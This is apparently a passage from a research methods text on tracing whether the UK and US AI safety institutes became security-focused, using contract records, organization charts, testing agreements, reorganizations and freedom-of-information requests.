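The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 439 suppliers that had won at least two contracts, which they reduced to 338 by assigning subsidiaries to their parent companies. Close to three-quarters of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, but state-owned defence groups and research institutions with long-standing military ties still dominated the top of the list. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039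 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (the study reports 16).

This study, too, measures AI bought for security purposes. It shows that the Chinese military wants AI and who sells it, but not whether Chinese officials treat AI as a danger. A follow-up by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examines the military's requests for proposals, which describe what the buyer wants in more detail than award notices do. In AI risk research, too, the request is usually the better document for coding a contract's purpose, and the award is better for coding its value and supplier.

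### What AISI buys

AISI's contracts are much more relevant to the question because the institute exists to study AI risks. In early 2024, it bought cyber evaluations and advice on safeguards (Contracts Finder, 2024). Its largest purchase in the table below is a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization, to test models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks and act autonomously (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). Contracts Finder (2026) lists a contract for ways to monitor the risks of using AI in critical national infrastructure, and Stotles lists the supplier as RAND Europe, a policy research institute.

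These are not all of AISI's contracts, but they show how the coding works:

| Start | Work | Value | Likely code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Cyber evaluations and advice | £293,151 | Threat | Contracts Finder |
| February 2024 | Attacks by human experts on models' safeguards | £160,750 | System protection | Contracts Finder |
| October 2024 | Running a fund for tests of dangerous capabilities | £2,300,000 | Threat | DSIT |
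| November 2024 | Analysis of how criminals might defeat safeguards | £298,630 | Threat and system protection | DSIT |
| July 2025 | Tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5,000,000 | Threat | DSIT |
| January 2026 | Monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 | Unclear | Contracts Finder |

The four contracts from before the renaming are worth £3.05 million and the two from after it £5.35 million, a rise of 75 per cent. Nearly all of the later sum is for one contract with Rethink Priorities. DSIT originally estimated that contract at £2.5 million, and at that price the total would have fallen by 7 per cent. If the later total included the £10.5 million award to the National Physical Laboratory in DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the rise would be fivefold. But that award comes from DSIT, AISI's parent department, and covers four years.

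The contracts' purposes are more informative than their values. All four of the earlier contracts concern dangerous capabilities or safeguards against their misuse. Stotles' *AI Safety Institute* records another 2024 purchase, of automated tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology. AISI was paying outsiders for security work a year before ministers put "security" in its name. This supports Kyle's assurance that the work would not change, and suggests that in Britain security work came before the new official language.

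An institute's contracts may not be representative of its work. AISI has reason to contract out work its own staff cannot do, which may include testing a model's knowledge of pathogens, since that requires biologists. Permanent staff working on bias might not need any contracts. A stronger test would compare the contracts with job postings and publications from the same months.

Some of what AISI bought after the renaming went beyond security. The notice titled "5000000" sought participants for about 20 "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people perform a task, and for 20 to 40 studies of AI's impacts on people. In April 2025, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) sought an organization to employ the staff who produce the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for which AISI provides the secretariat. AISI would probably have bought less such work if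 it had narrowed its focus to national security.

The suppliers do not suggest a turn towards the defence industry either. They include Faculty, a British AI company; Smarter Society, which ran the fund for outside tests; and RAND Europe. RAND Europe's involvement is ambiguous evidence, because its American parent began as a research project for the US Air Force but now studies many civilian subjects too. A contract with a defence ministry as joint buyer would be much stronger evidence of securitization.

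A speech-act scholar would look for purchases that bypassed the normal rules. Both contracts from February 2024 were direct awards, in which DSIT chose the supplier without a competition. In 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract for security and programme support at AISI, citing the need for "immediate continuity of delivery". This justification concerns an interruption to existing work rather than a threat from AI. The official form can also make a purchase look more exceptional than it was. DSIT recorded the Rethink Priorities contract as an award without a prior call for competition, but the contract attracted 18 bids. DSIT had bought through RM6200, a British purchasing system in which approved AI suppliers compete for work without a fresh public notice.

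AISI also gives grants, which are harder to trace. DSIT (2025) advertised the institute's Challenge Fund on Contracts Finder, offering researchers between £50,000 and £200,000. The notice lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end date, so it can't be used to work out how long the research will last. It covers the fund as a whole and does not identify the winning projects. Anyone tracing the grants would have to collect those from AISI's announcements and code each one separately.

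National totals would not show any of this, because the four 2024 contracts in the table come to less than 1 per cent of what Stanford HAI counted for Britain that year.

### Searching for CAISI's contracts

CAISI is part of NIST, so a search should start with NIST as the buyer and then look in the descriptions for every name the centre has used. It should also cover the Department of Commerce, which may buy on NIST's behalf. Because a description may not mention CAISI, the researcher should read every NIST contract for testing AI models, including any that predate the centre.

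USAspending will still miss some spending, because payments from one federal agency to another do not normally appear there as contracts. But if Congress provides the money NIST requested for outside research at CAISI, the new contracts should show whether the centre is paying for tests of weapons risks or for general measurement.

### Mapping projects by the features they share

Giving each contract a single code loses information, such as whether projects for military partners also tend to be secret or to involve particular kinds of firm. Multiple correspondence analysis, a statistical method, can find such patterns by placing projects on a map so that those with similar features lie close together.

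The researcher records each project's features as categories, such as the type of supplier, the purpose and the intended user, and then calculates a distance between every pair of projects. Each feature on which two projects differ contributes 1/p + 1/q, where p and q are the shares of all projects in the two categories. The squared distance between the two projects is the sum of these contributions divided by the total number of features.

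Suppose universities carry out 50 per cent of an institute's projects, consultancies 40 per cent and defence laboratories 10 per cent. On this feature, a university project differs from a consultancy project by 1/0.5 + 1/0.4 = 4.5, and from a defence laboratory project by 1/0.5 + 1/0.1 = 12. Rare features therefore push projects further apart. This helps to reveal unusual partners, but it also lets one or two odd projects distort the map, so researchers often merge very rare categories.

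The method next finds the line along which the projects spread out most, then a second line at right angles to it, and so on. The researcher has to work out what each line, or axis, represents by looking at which features lie at each end.

Researchers have applied the method to 41 border-security projects that the EU funded under its Seventh Framework Programme for research (2007–2013). They found three approaches to control. One group watched remote areas for rare events, another sorted dense flows of people into the harmless and the dangerous, and a third tracked cargo through data. Europe's borders were therefore changing in several ways, not simply becoming harder or more virtual. The map also showed where the projects' more critical participants were and indicated that the structure of the funding kept irregular migrants out of their view.

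Such a map improves on the continuum that Léonard and Kaunert used for Frontex, because a continuum shows movement along only one line. An AI institute might move closer to intelligence agencies on cyber-attacks while doing more civilian work on AI's social effects, and a map could show both. But the first two axes in the border study captured only 14.3 and 11.1 per cent of the variation between projects. Although percentages in this method tend to be low even when the pattern is real, a two-dimensional map still leaves out much of the detail. The table also contains far too few AISI contracts for the method. It would be more useful for a few dozen AISI grants, mapped with the same features before and after the renaming.

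### What the databases leave out

The US Department of Defense often pays for prototypes with "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most procurement rules, and a search limited to standard contracts can miss them. When the department works through a consortium of companies, the public record may name only the consortium's manager. In Britain, some research contracts are exempt from the Procurement Act. DSIT used this exemption for AI tutoring software, according to Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, but still published a notice. A department that relied on the exemption might publish less, which could leave gaps in the record of AISI's spending, since much of what it buys is research.

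Subcontracts are another gap. Smarter Society received £2.3 million to administer AISI's fund for outside tests, but the contract notice does not name the specialist organizations that wrote them. A dataset built from such notices would list a small company as one of AISI's main suppliers and omit those specialists. American contractors have to report some of their subcontracts, but the records are less complete further down the chain.

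Purchasing systems such as RM6200 also hide part of the record, because the detailed invitation goes only to approved suppliers. Officials may remove the most useful parts of a contract before publishing it. DSIT released only a redacted version of the order form for Faculty's work on safeguards. A redaction might protect a price, a person's name or a method of attack, so it isn't evidence of securitization unless officials give their reason.

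Some of the most important arrangements involve no payment, so contract databases don't record them. For example, a developer may give a government free access to an unreleased model, as under CAISI's testing agreements. An institute could therefore gain far more access to powerful models while its contract spending stayed the same.

Public databases omit classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues say their public dataset almost certainly understates what the Chinese military buys, and the same must be true of the American and British records. A researcher who sees AISI's threat contracts decline should therefore check whether the same suppliers or staff have moved to a security agency before concluding that the institute has lost interest in threats.

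## Organization charts, mandates and joint bodies

Organization charts, mandates (official lists of a body's tasks) and the founding documents of joint bodies show how an institute fits into the rest of government. So do the testing agreements that contract databases miss.

Researchers can use organization charts and mandates to find out whom an institute reports to, whom it must consult, who receives its results, and which legal powers and secrecy rules apply. NIST's current mandate for CAISI covers most of this. CAISI must coordinate its tests with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It relies on voluntary agreements, so it can't force a developer to hand over a model. It leads only "unclassified" evaluations, which implies that another body leads any classified ones. The mandate does not specify who receives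 the results.

A change in a body's terms, such as its legal powers, would usually be better evidence of securitization than a new name, but it still needs interpreting. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. If Parliament gave the institute the power to demand models, that would be a large change, but medicines regulators have similar powers over drug companies. The new power would be evidence of securitization only if ministers justified it by a security threat or let security agencies use it.

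### How to compare dated versions

Governments often edit web pages without announcing it, so a researcher needs several versions of each page:

1. List the pages to follow, and record their addresses as well as their titles. CAISI has had two new names, but its main page still has "aisi" in the address.
2. Collect old versions. The Internet Archive and the UK Government Web Archive save copies of official pages, and many pages on GOV.UK, the British government's website, carry a list of updates.
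3. Date each change as a range. If an archive saved the old text on 1 March and the new text on 20 April, the change happened at some point in those seven weeks.
4. Put the new name into the old version, then compare the two texts with software that highlights differences. Whatever it highlights is more than a change of name.
5. Sort what is left into changes to tasks, members, reporting lines and legal powers, and set minor edits aside.
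6. Look for other copies of the same document, since an official may have edited only one.

The fourth step matters most for American pages because of the government-wide switch to the term "super intelligence", which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes. Without this step, the software would highlight almost every line of CAISI's task list, even though little else in it has changed since June 2025.

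The number of edits to a page is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed, because most edits are trivial. One archive holds two versions, 84 minutes apart, of *Ministerial appointments* (2025), a British press release about a cabinet reshuffle. Between them, someone changed "5 September 2025" in the title to "September 2025", presumably because the appointments were going to take more than a day.

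Other edits can mislead a researcher about dates. NIST published the press release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* on 20 November 2024 and added a paragraph about the taskforce's later growth on 4 May 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's copy appears to lack that paragraph. A researcher who treated the current NIST page as a 2024 record would have the wrong baseline for the taskforce.

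### What NIST's charts leave out

NIST's budget submission for fiscal 2027 contains a current and a proposed organization chart. Neither shows CAISI, although CAISI's work is the only programme for which NIST requested an increase.

Both charts omit CAISI, although they had room for it. The current chart details the semiconductor offices, down to one for risk management, and both charts include a programme that gives awards to well-run organizations. NIST had also updated the proposed chart to match a reorganization it reported to Congress in April 2026. That update replaced the semiconductor detail with an executive director for semiconductor investment. CAISI may be missing because it sits inside a larger unit, or because the charts show only offices that the department has formally established.

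Both charts also have a box for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers, even though the same submission would end its federal funding and cut its posts from 89 to zero.

A researcher who compared only the charts would conclude that NIST was reorganizing its semiconductor work and learn nothing about AI. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a chart that a missing body is unimportant or that a listed one will last.

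### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024, when the American institute still had "safety" in its name, it set up a joint body called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST, the founding members were:

- the Department of Defense, including its main AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications
- the Department of Energy, along with ten national laboratories that belong to it
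- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The institute chairs the taskforce. Members develop tests together, assess risks to national security and run exercises in which experts attack models to find weaknesses. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities".

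TRAINS is better evidence than an organization chart. A chart shows lines of authority inside one organization, while the securitization of AI risk work would often involve links between organizations. Several departments had to agree to join TRAINS, and each had to contribute expertise or equipment. Its membership list is dated, so researchers can compare it with later lists. TRAINS also fits Léonard and Kaunert's test of cooperation with security bodies.

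By that test, the institute was doing security work seven months before it became CAISI. Officials were already using security language by then, although the institute's name referred to safety, not security. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called trustworthy AI a "national security imperative" in the launch announcement, and the taskforce carried out a presidential memorandum on AI and national security.

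The taskforce's growth is harder to measure. In its added paragraph, NIST says that TRAINS has continued to expand and that it had "more than 10 agencies" as members in May 2026. But the launch list includes only four departments apart from Commerce, or 14 bodies if every named office, agency and laboratory is counted separately. Membership could therefore have more than doubled or hardly changed, depending on how members are counted. A list of the current members would settle this and also show whether the newcomers were security agencies or bodies like the National Institutes of Health.

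A joint body can also exist mainly on paper, so records of how often TRAINS meets, who sets its agenda and which tests its members have changed would be stronger evidence. As long as a standards agency chairs the taskforce, security agencies may be helping with a civilian programme, much as Boswell found counter-terrorism officials borrowing migration control databases. If the NSA became chair, that would suggest that a security agency had begun to direct the work.

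### Testing agreements and who sees the results

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They allow CAISI to test models before release and do related research.

According to the May announcement, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, each agreement has one version from before CAISI's renaming and one from after. Comparing the two versions would be unusually useful, but the announcements only summarize them, so it is unclear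 whether the new terms added security work, dropped other research or merely updated the institute's name.

The summaries only partly show who sees the results. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Staff from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, so defence and intelligence staff presumably see at least some of the findings. Developers do too, since Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and voluntary product improvements.

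The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's mandate to lead unclassified evaluations. Perhaps another agency leads the classified tests and CAISI contributes staff or methods.

The public sees much less. One of CAISI's published reports assesses GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI can test such a model without a confidential agreement, so its published reports may overrepresent foreign models relative to unreleased American ones.

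Even less is public about a newer testing programme. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for it in August 2026 but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could share models with other governments. Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that companies may have little choice even though the scheme is voluntary.

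*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA has a key role in this programme. In November 2024, the agency was one of many members of a taskforce run by a standards agency. Its larger role, which appeared 14 months after CAISI was renamed, is probably the strongest sign of securitization in the American organizational records.

It is still unclear whether the NSA decides which dangers to test for or only supplies expertise. Its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the process were confidential. The secrecy is hard to interpret because the government may be protecting companies' trade secrets as well as its own secrets.

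### Where AISI sits in government

British records also leave out the AI Security Institute (AISI), but the reason is clearer. On 14 July 2026, DSIT (2026) published a statement of who answers to Parliament for each part of its spending. Its diagram includes bodies as small as the Copyright Tribunal but not AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff. The diagram covers organizations formally separate from the department's core, whereas AISI's home page describes it as a directorate, meaning an internal division of DSIT.

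AISI has a chair and an advisory board, but as a directorate of DSIT it answered through the department's senior managers to its top civil servant. A separate body would normally have its own accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its money, and often a board with legal duties. Because AISI was a directorate, ministers could change its priorities, or move it, without passing a law.

British departments publish staff charts showing their posts as of 31 March and 30 September each year. The underlying data list the post that each senior official reports to and the number of junior staff below. A researcher can use them to find AISI's director, follow the reporting line upwards and count the posts underneath. The charts for September 2024 and March 2025 date from before and after AISI's renaming. However, departments can withhold sensitive posts, and junior job titles are often too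 general to show who works on security.

Eight days after DSIT published its statement, the government announced that it would break up DSIT. Andy Burnham had just replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed AISI in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which includes the core of the Cabinet Office.

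Later documents are inconsistent about whether the move had happened. In September, the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November, AISI's website carried *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) above a footer that still placed the institute in DSIT. The prime minister's office published the same letter on GOV.UK (AI Security Institute, 2026).

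| Date in 2026 | Record | Where it places AISI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | DSIT's accounting statement | Not mentioned |
| 22 July | Fact sheet | Due to move to the Cabinet Office |
| 24 July | Press release on the AI Taskforce | Due to move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| 23 September | Announcement of Leung's appointment | Cabinet Office is the publisher |
| 30 November | AISI's letter on its own website | Still in DSIT |
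| 30 November | The same letter on GOV.UK | Prime minister's office is the publisher |

AISI had probably moved in practice by September, but nobody had updated the footer on its website. The publisher named on a web page is only weak evidence of such a move. The staff chart for September 2026 would be better evidence, as would a letter about the reorganization that three ministers sent to the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 8 September. The committee keeps the letter with the evidence it took on the changes.

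The move brought AISI closer to security officials, at least on the organization chart. The Cabinet Office houses the staff who support the National Security Council, and Starmer (2026) announced in April that it would permanently manage the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work on major threats to Britain. But the department also runs much of the civil service. In the July announcements, the government justified the new arrangements by growth and better public services. The same reorganization moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for security risks, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. If ministers had wanted to gather security work at the centre of government, they would probably have kept that unit there.

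### AISI's ties to security bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had formal ties to security bodies long before "security" was added to its name. In September 2023, the director of GCHQ was already on the advisory board of the taskforce that preceded it. In 2026, AISI still described the board as a mix of leaders in national security and machine learning.

When ministers announced AISI's new name in February 2025, they also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Both involve joint work, whereas an advisory board can only offer advice, so on paper AISI's links to security bodies became closer. To show that they became closer in practice, a researcher would need the terms of both arrangements and evidence that staff had not already been working together informally.

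By 2026, a security minister was presenting AISI's work as part of national defence against cyber-attacks. *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) mentions the institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos model shortly after a passage on classified intelligence. The minister and the science secretary had also just signed a public letter urging businesses to improve their cybersecurity. This shows that people responsible for security use AISI's results, but not that they choose its tests.

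AISI has continued its work on other subjects under the Cabinet Office. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October speech on AI's risks, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards, a task closer to NIST's work than to intelligence work.

### The cyber security transfer of June 2025

On 3 June 2025, four months after AISI's renaming, Starmer (2025) told Parliament in *Machinery of Government* that responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector would move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT immediately. Because of their timing, the renaming and the transfer could look like parts of one shift, in which a science department was turning into a security department.

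The transfer gave DSIT the job of making sure that public bodies protected their own computers. Some records suggest a broader change, such as DSIT's accounting statement, which describes a transfer of "Cyber Security". But DSIT had been in charge of cyber policy for the wider economy since 2023, and the National Cyber Security Centre stayed in GCHQ.

One interpretation is that the transfer brought security into a science department. DSIT acquired officials who deal with hostile states and criminals, and they may have brought their habits and contacts with them, as Bigo's work would predict. The other is that the transfer extended civilian control over security, because a department concerned with research and digital services took over work that had belonged to the centre of government.

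Most of the evidence favours the second interpretation. Starmer's stated reason was to integrate cyber security into the Government Digital Service, which builds digital services for the public. That service had moved to DSIT 11 months earlier, as Civil Service World's *DSIT takes on responsibility for government cybersecurity* notes, so the change put cyber security in the same department as the systems it protected. In January 2026, the minister introduced DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) with examples from public services, including an attack on a pathology supplier that delayed more than 11,000 medical appointments and procedures. Starmer's 2025 statement also moved the promotion of defence exports from the business department to the Ministry of Defence, which is a much clearer case of a security ministry taking over civilian work.

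After the break-up of DSIT, cyber security followed the Government Digital Service to the culture department, while AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Ministers would probably have kept the two together if they had seen cyber security and AI security as a single mission. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) described the split as the first time that AI security had been separate from the cyber brief. That is true of cyber policy for the wider economy, but responsibility for protecting the government's own systems had been in the same department as AISI for only 13 months.

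However, reorganizations are a noisy source. Dunlop (2026), in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, saw most of the break-up as a return to pre-2023 arrangements and struggled to see the reason for it. Ministers may have split cyber from AI without giving much thought to either.

A move can also change who works together, whatever its purpose. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic questioned whether AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre could stay coordinated once responsibility for AI and cyber policy was split between different parts of government. If their joint projects continue, the working relationship matters more than the departmental boundary, but if the projects decline, AISI may have become less closely tied to cyber security officials even as it moved nearer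 to the prime minister.

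## Freedom-of-information requests

Governments keep many records that they don't publish, and a freedom-of-information (FOI) request is a legal demand for a copy. Researchers can choose what to request, although officials decide how much to release. For example, the terms of AISI's joint team with the Home Office would show more about the team's work than the press release that announced it. The two versions of CAISI's early testing agreements would be similarly informative.

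### How the laws work

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, the US Freedom of Information Act and the EU's Regulation 1049/2001 follow the same basic procedure. A requester describes the records they want, and the public body searches for them and must release whatever is not exempt.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Anyone | Almost anyone | EU citizens and residents, and organizations registered in the EU |
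| Who must answer | Most public bodies, but not GCHQ | Federal agencies, including the NSA, but not Congress or the courts | The Commission, Council, Parliament and most EU agencies |
| Deadline | 20 working days, longer if officials need to weigh the public interest | 20 working days, plus 10 in "unusual circumstances" | 15 working days, plus 15 in exceptional cases |
| Cost | Central government can refuse if the search would take over 24 hours | Fees, with waivers for requests in the public interest | Electronic copies are free |
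| How to challenge a refusal | Internal review, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then a tribunal | Appeal to the agency, then a federal court | A second application, then the EU's General Court or the Ombudsman |

The British Act covered the AI Security Institute (AISI) when it was part of DSIT and still covers it now that it is part of the Cabinet Office. The American Act covers CAISI as part of NIST, and the EU's AI Office is covered as part of the Commission. Coverage of temporary bodies can be less clear. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* describes a lawsuit for the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body that worked largely in secret for its first year. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that the American Act applied to the commission.

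The British cost limit makes broad requests risky. Checking 1,500 emails at a minute each would take 25 hours, which exceeds the limit, so officials could refuse the request before considering what the emails contained. Splitting the request may not help, because officials can add together the costs of similar requests that one person makes within 60 working days.

US agencies often miss their deadlines for answering requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days. A requester can sue once an agency misses its deadline, but that requires a lawyer or a lot of time.

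Five kinds of exemption are most likely to block records about AI risk:

| Reason for secrecy | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Section 24, with a public interest test | Exemption 1, if the record is classified | Public security and defence, with no public interest test |
| Involvement of security bodies | Section 23, with no public interest test | Exemption 3, where another law requires secrecy | No separate exception |
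| International relations | Section 27, with a public interest test | Exemption 1, if the record is classified | No public interest test |
| Policy formation | Section 35, with a public interest test | Exemption 5 | Decision-making, with a public interest test |
| Commercial interests | Section 43, with a public interest test | Exemption 4 | Public interest test |

Where a public interest test applies, officials must release the record unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure. One AISI report on an unreleased model could involve all five reasons, if it drew on GCHQ's advice, American test results and a developer's trade secrets, and ministers were still deciding what to do about it.

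Section 23 protects information that came from or relates to bodies such as GCHQ, however harmless it is. Section 24 protects other information where national security requires secrecy. A section 23 refusal would therefore be good evidence that a security body was involved, but departments can cite the two sections as alternatives, without revealing which applies, to hide that involvement.

### Requests to British bodies

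Several published responses concern AISI or events connected with it. In September 2024, someone asked DSIT about an AISI conference in San Francisco, including the names of those invited "and/or the organisations they will represent". DSIT's *Response* (2024) gave the selection criteria but withheld individuals' names as personal data, and did not mention the organizations. The requester pointed out the omission, and nine days later DSIT's follow-up *Response* (2024) listed 44 organizations.

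The list includes America's cybersecurity agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence body whose partnership with AISI ministers announced four months later. DSIT confusingly calls the researchers "signatories" to commitments that companies had signed, but they appear to be the outside experts invited. The list is only modest evidence that AISI had contact with the defence laboratory before "security" was added to the institute's name, because most of the other organizations were universities, think tanks and research groups with no security role.

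Narrow questions get the clearest answers. DSIT (2024) took 18 days to disclose that the Bletchley summit had cost it £27.7 million. When someone asked what interests the technology investor Matt Clifford had declared for his AISI role, DSIT (2024) published his declaration on GOV.UK and then technically withheld it under section 21, which exempts information that is already accessible. Anyone who counted exemptions would record a refusal, even though the request led DSIT to publish the declaration. DSIT also released Clifford's appointment letter, with some personal details removed.

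The best-documented national security refusal at DSIT concerns a different team, which monitors disinformation. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), a requester asked in January 2025 for reports that a contractor had written for the team during one week of the 2024 election campaign. DSIT had deleted all but one of them under its retention policy. It withheld the remaining report under section 24, along with the number of posts the team had referred to social media companies in June 2024.

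The requester complained to the ICO. In October 2025, nine months after the request, DSIT released the number, ten, and most likely much of the report, since it now claimed the exemption only for certain passages. The ICO agreed that DSIT could withhold those passages. The ICO interprets section 24 as requiring a real possibility of harm to national security, though the harm need not be direct or immediate. DSIT had at first argued that it could not safely release any of the report, so a department's first use of the exemption is weak evidence of how sensitive a record is.

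MPs can put questions to ministers instead, but ministers can decline without citing an exemption. In January 2026, Narayan responded to a question about which companies had let AISI test their latest models before release by saying that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### Requests to American agencies

The earliest request about CAISI's predecessor came two weeks after the Biden administration announced the institute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, asked NIST for records on the institute's charter, mission, staffing, funding sources and legal authority, according to the foundation's *Complaint* (2024). Those records would make an excellent baseline for a study of CAISI. NIST acknowledged the request but missed its deadline of 13 December 2023, and the foundation sued in January 2024.

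A journalist had more success with a much shorter request. In April 2024, Feathers requested the agendas and minutes of the consortium of outside organizations that worked with the institute (*AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, 2024). NIST sent documents and marked the request as completed. Such minutes could show how much time the consortium's working groups spent on national security compared with subjects such as bias.

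In March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF 2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for the institute's documents containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". The results could help show whether the institute had worked on the social harms that disappeared from its task list three months later. But the request also covered any paragraph containing both "bias" and "model", which would bring in many technical papers about statistical errors. It covered documents only up to 20 January 2025, so the results could not show what happened to the work under the new administration.

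The most revealing refusal concerns the White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models. On 7 August 2026, the campaign group Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to four bodies for the text, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. The group's lawyer, El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, described the results by 1 September:

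- The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days, because it had few staff to search for and review the records.
- The White House science office refused to open an attachment and asked the group to paste the request into an email.
- The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the request.

These differences reflect how the offices handled their mail and are not evidence of how they saw AI. Protect Democracy sued and later narrowed its request. On 30 October the cyber director's office, replying for all four bodies, withheld all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this came despite a September agreement with the group.

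Even when an agency refuses to release any records, its refusal can supply titles and dates for reconstructing how a policy developed. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported on a refusal that came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The index listed the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. It also listed a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, nine days before the president signed the order that called for the framework.

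Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, yet El-Mallawany cites reports that the White House had acknowledged the framework was not classified. Perhaps that acknowledgment was mistaken, or only some passages were classified. Officials may also have classified the framework after the request, which American rules allow under stricter conditions. That would be much better evidence of securitization than the refusal itself, so the date of classification is worth pursuing.

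On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two models within 90 minutes, an unusual use of emergency-style power under export controls. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) mentions the order as background, but covers only the legal basis of the framework and of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A speech-act scholar might find the order more interesting, and a separate request for the advice behind it could show whether officials justified it by a threat.

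### Designing a request

Kevin Walby and Mike Larsen's *Access to Information and Freedom of Information Requests* (2012) describes such requests as a neglected means of "data production" in the social sciences. Researchers help produce the data because the records they receive depend on how they word their requests and negotiate with officials. Walby and Larsen also discuss the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because someone is watching. For example, officials who expect requests may write less down.

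*Theorizing Freedom of Information* (Luscombe and Walby, 2017) applies actor-network theory, which examines how people and objects jointly produce a result. In this case, filing systems and search software shape a disclosure along with the officials who approve it. The paper also uses the idea of a "live archive", meaning records that a government is still using and changing. DSIT's deleted election reports were all less than seven months old when someone asked for them, which shows why researchers should not wait too long to request records.

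Under Walby and Larsen's approach, researchers would keep all their emails with the FOI office as well as the records it releases. In the American foundation's case, the Commerce Department refused to search the files of "any person with supervisory responsibilities" for certain AI rules and asked for names or job titles. The foundation argued that the law did not require either, but supplying job titles at the start would have avoided the dispute. NIST's staff pages and job postings are good sources for these titles.

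Sending the same request to several bodies is also worthwhile. The Home Office should have its own copy of any agreement on AISI's criminal misuse team, and may redact different passages. *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit*, a release under Scotland's separate FOI law, contains most of the Scottish Government's exchanges about the Bletchley summit.

### A model request

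The following request to the Cabinet Office is designed to test whether AISI's work changed around its renaming:

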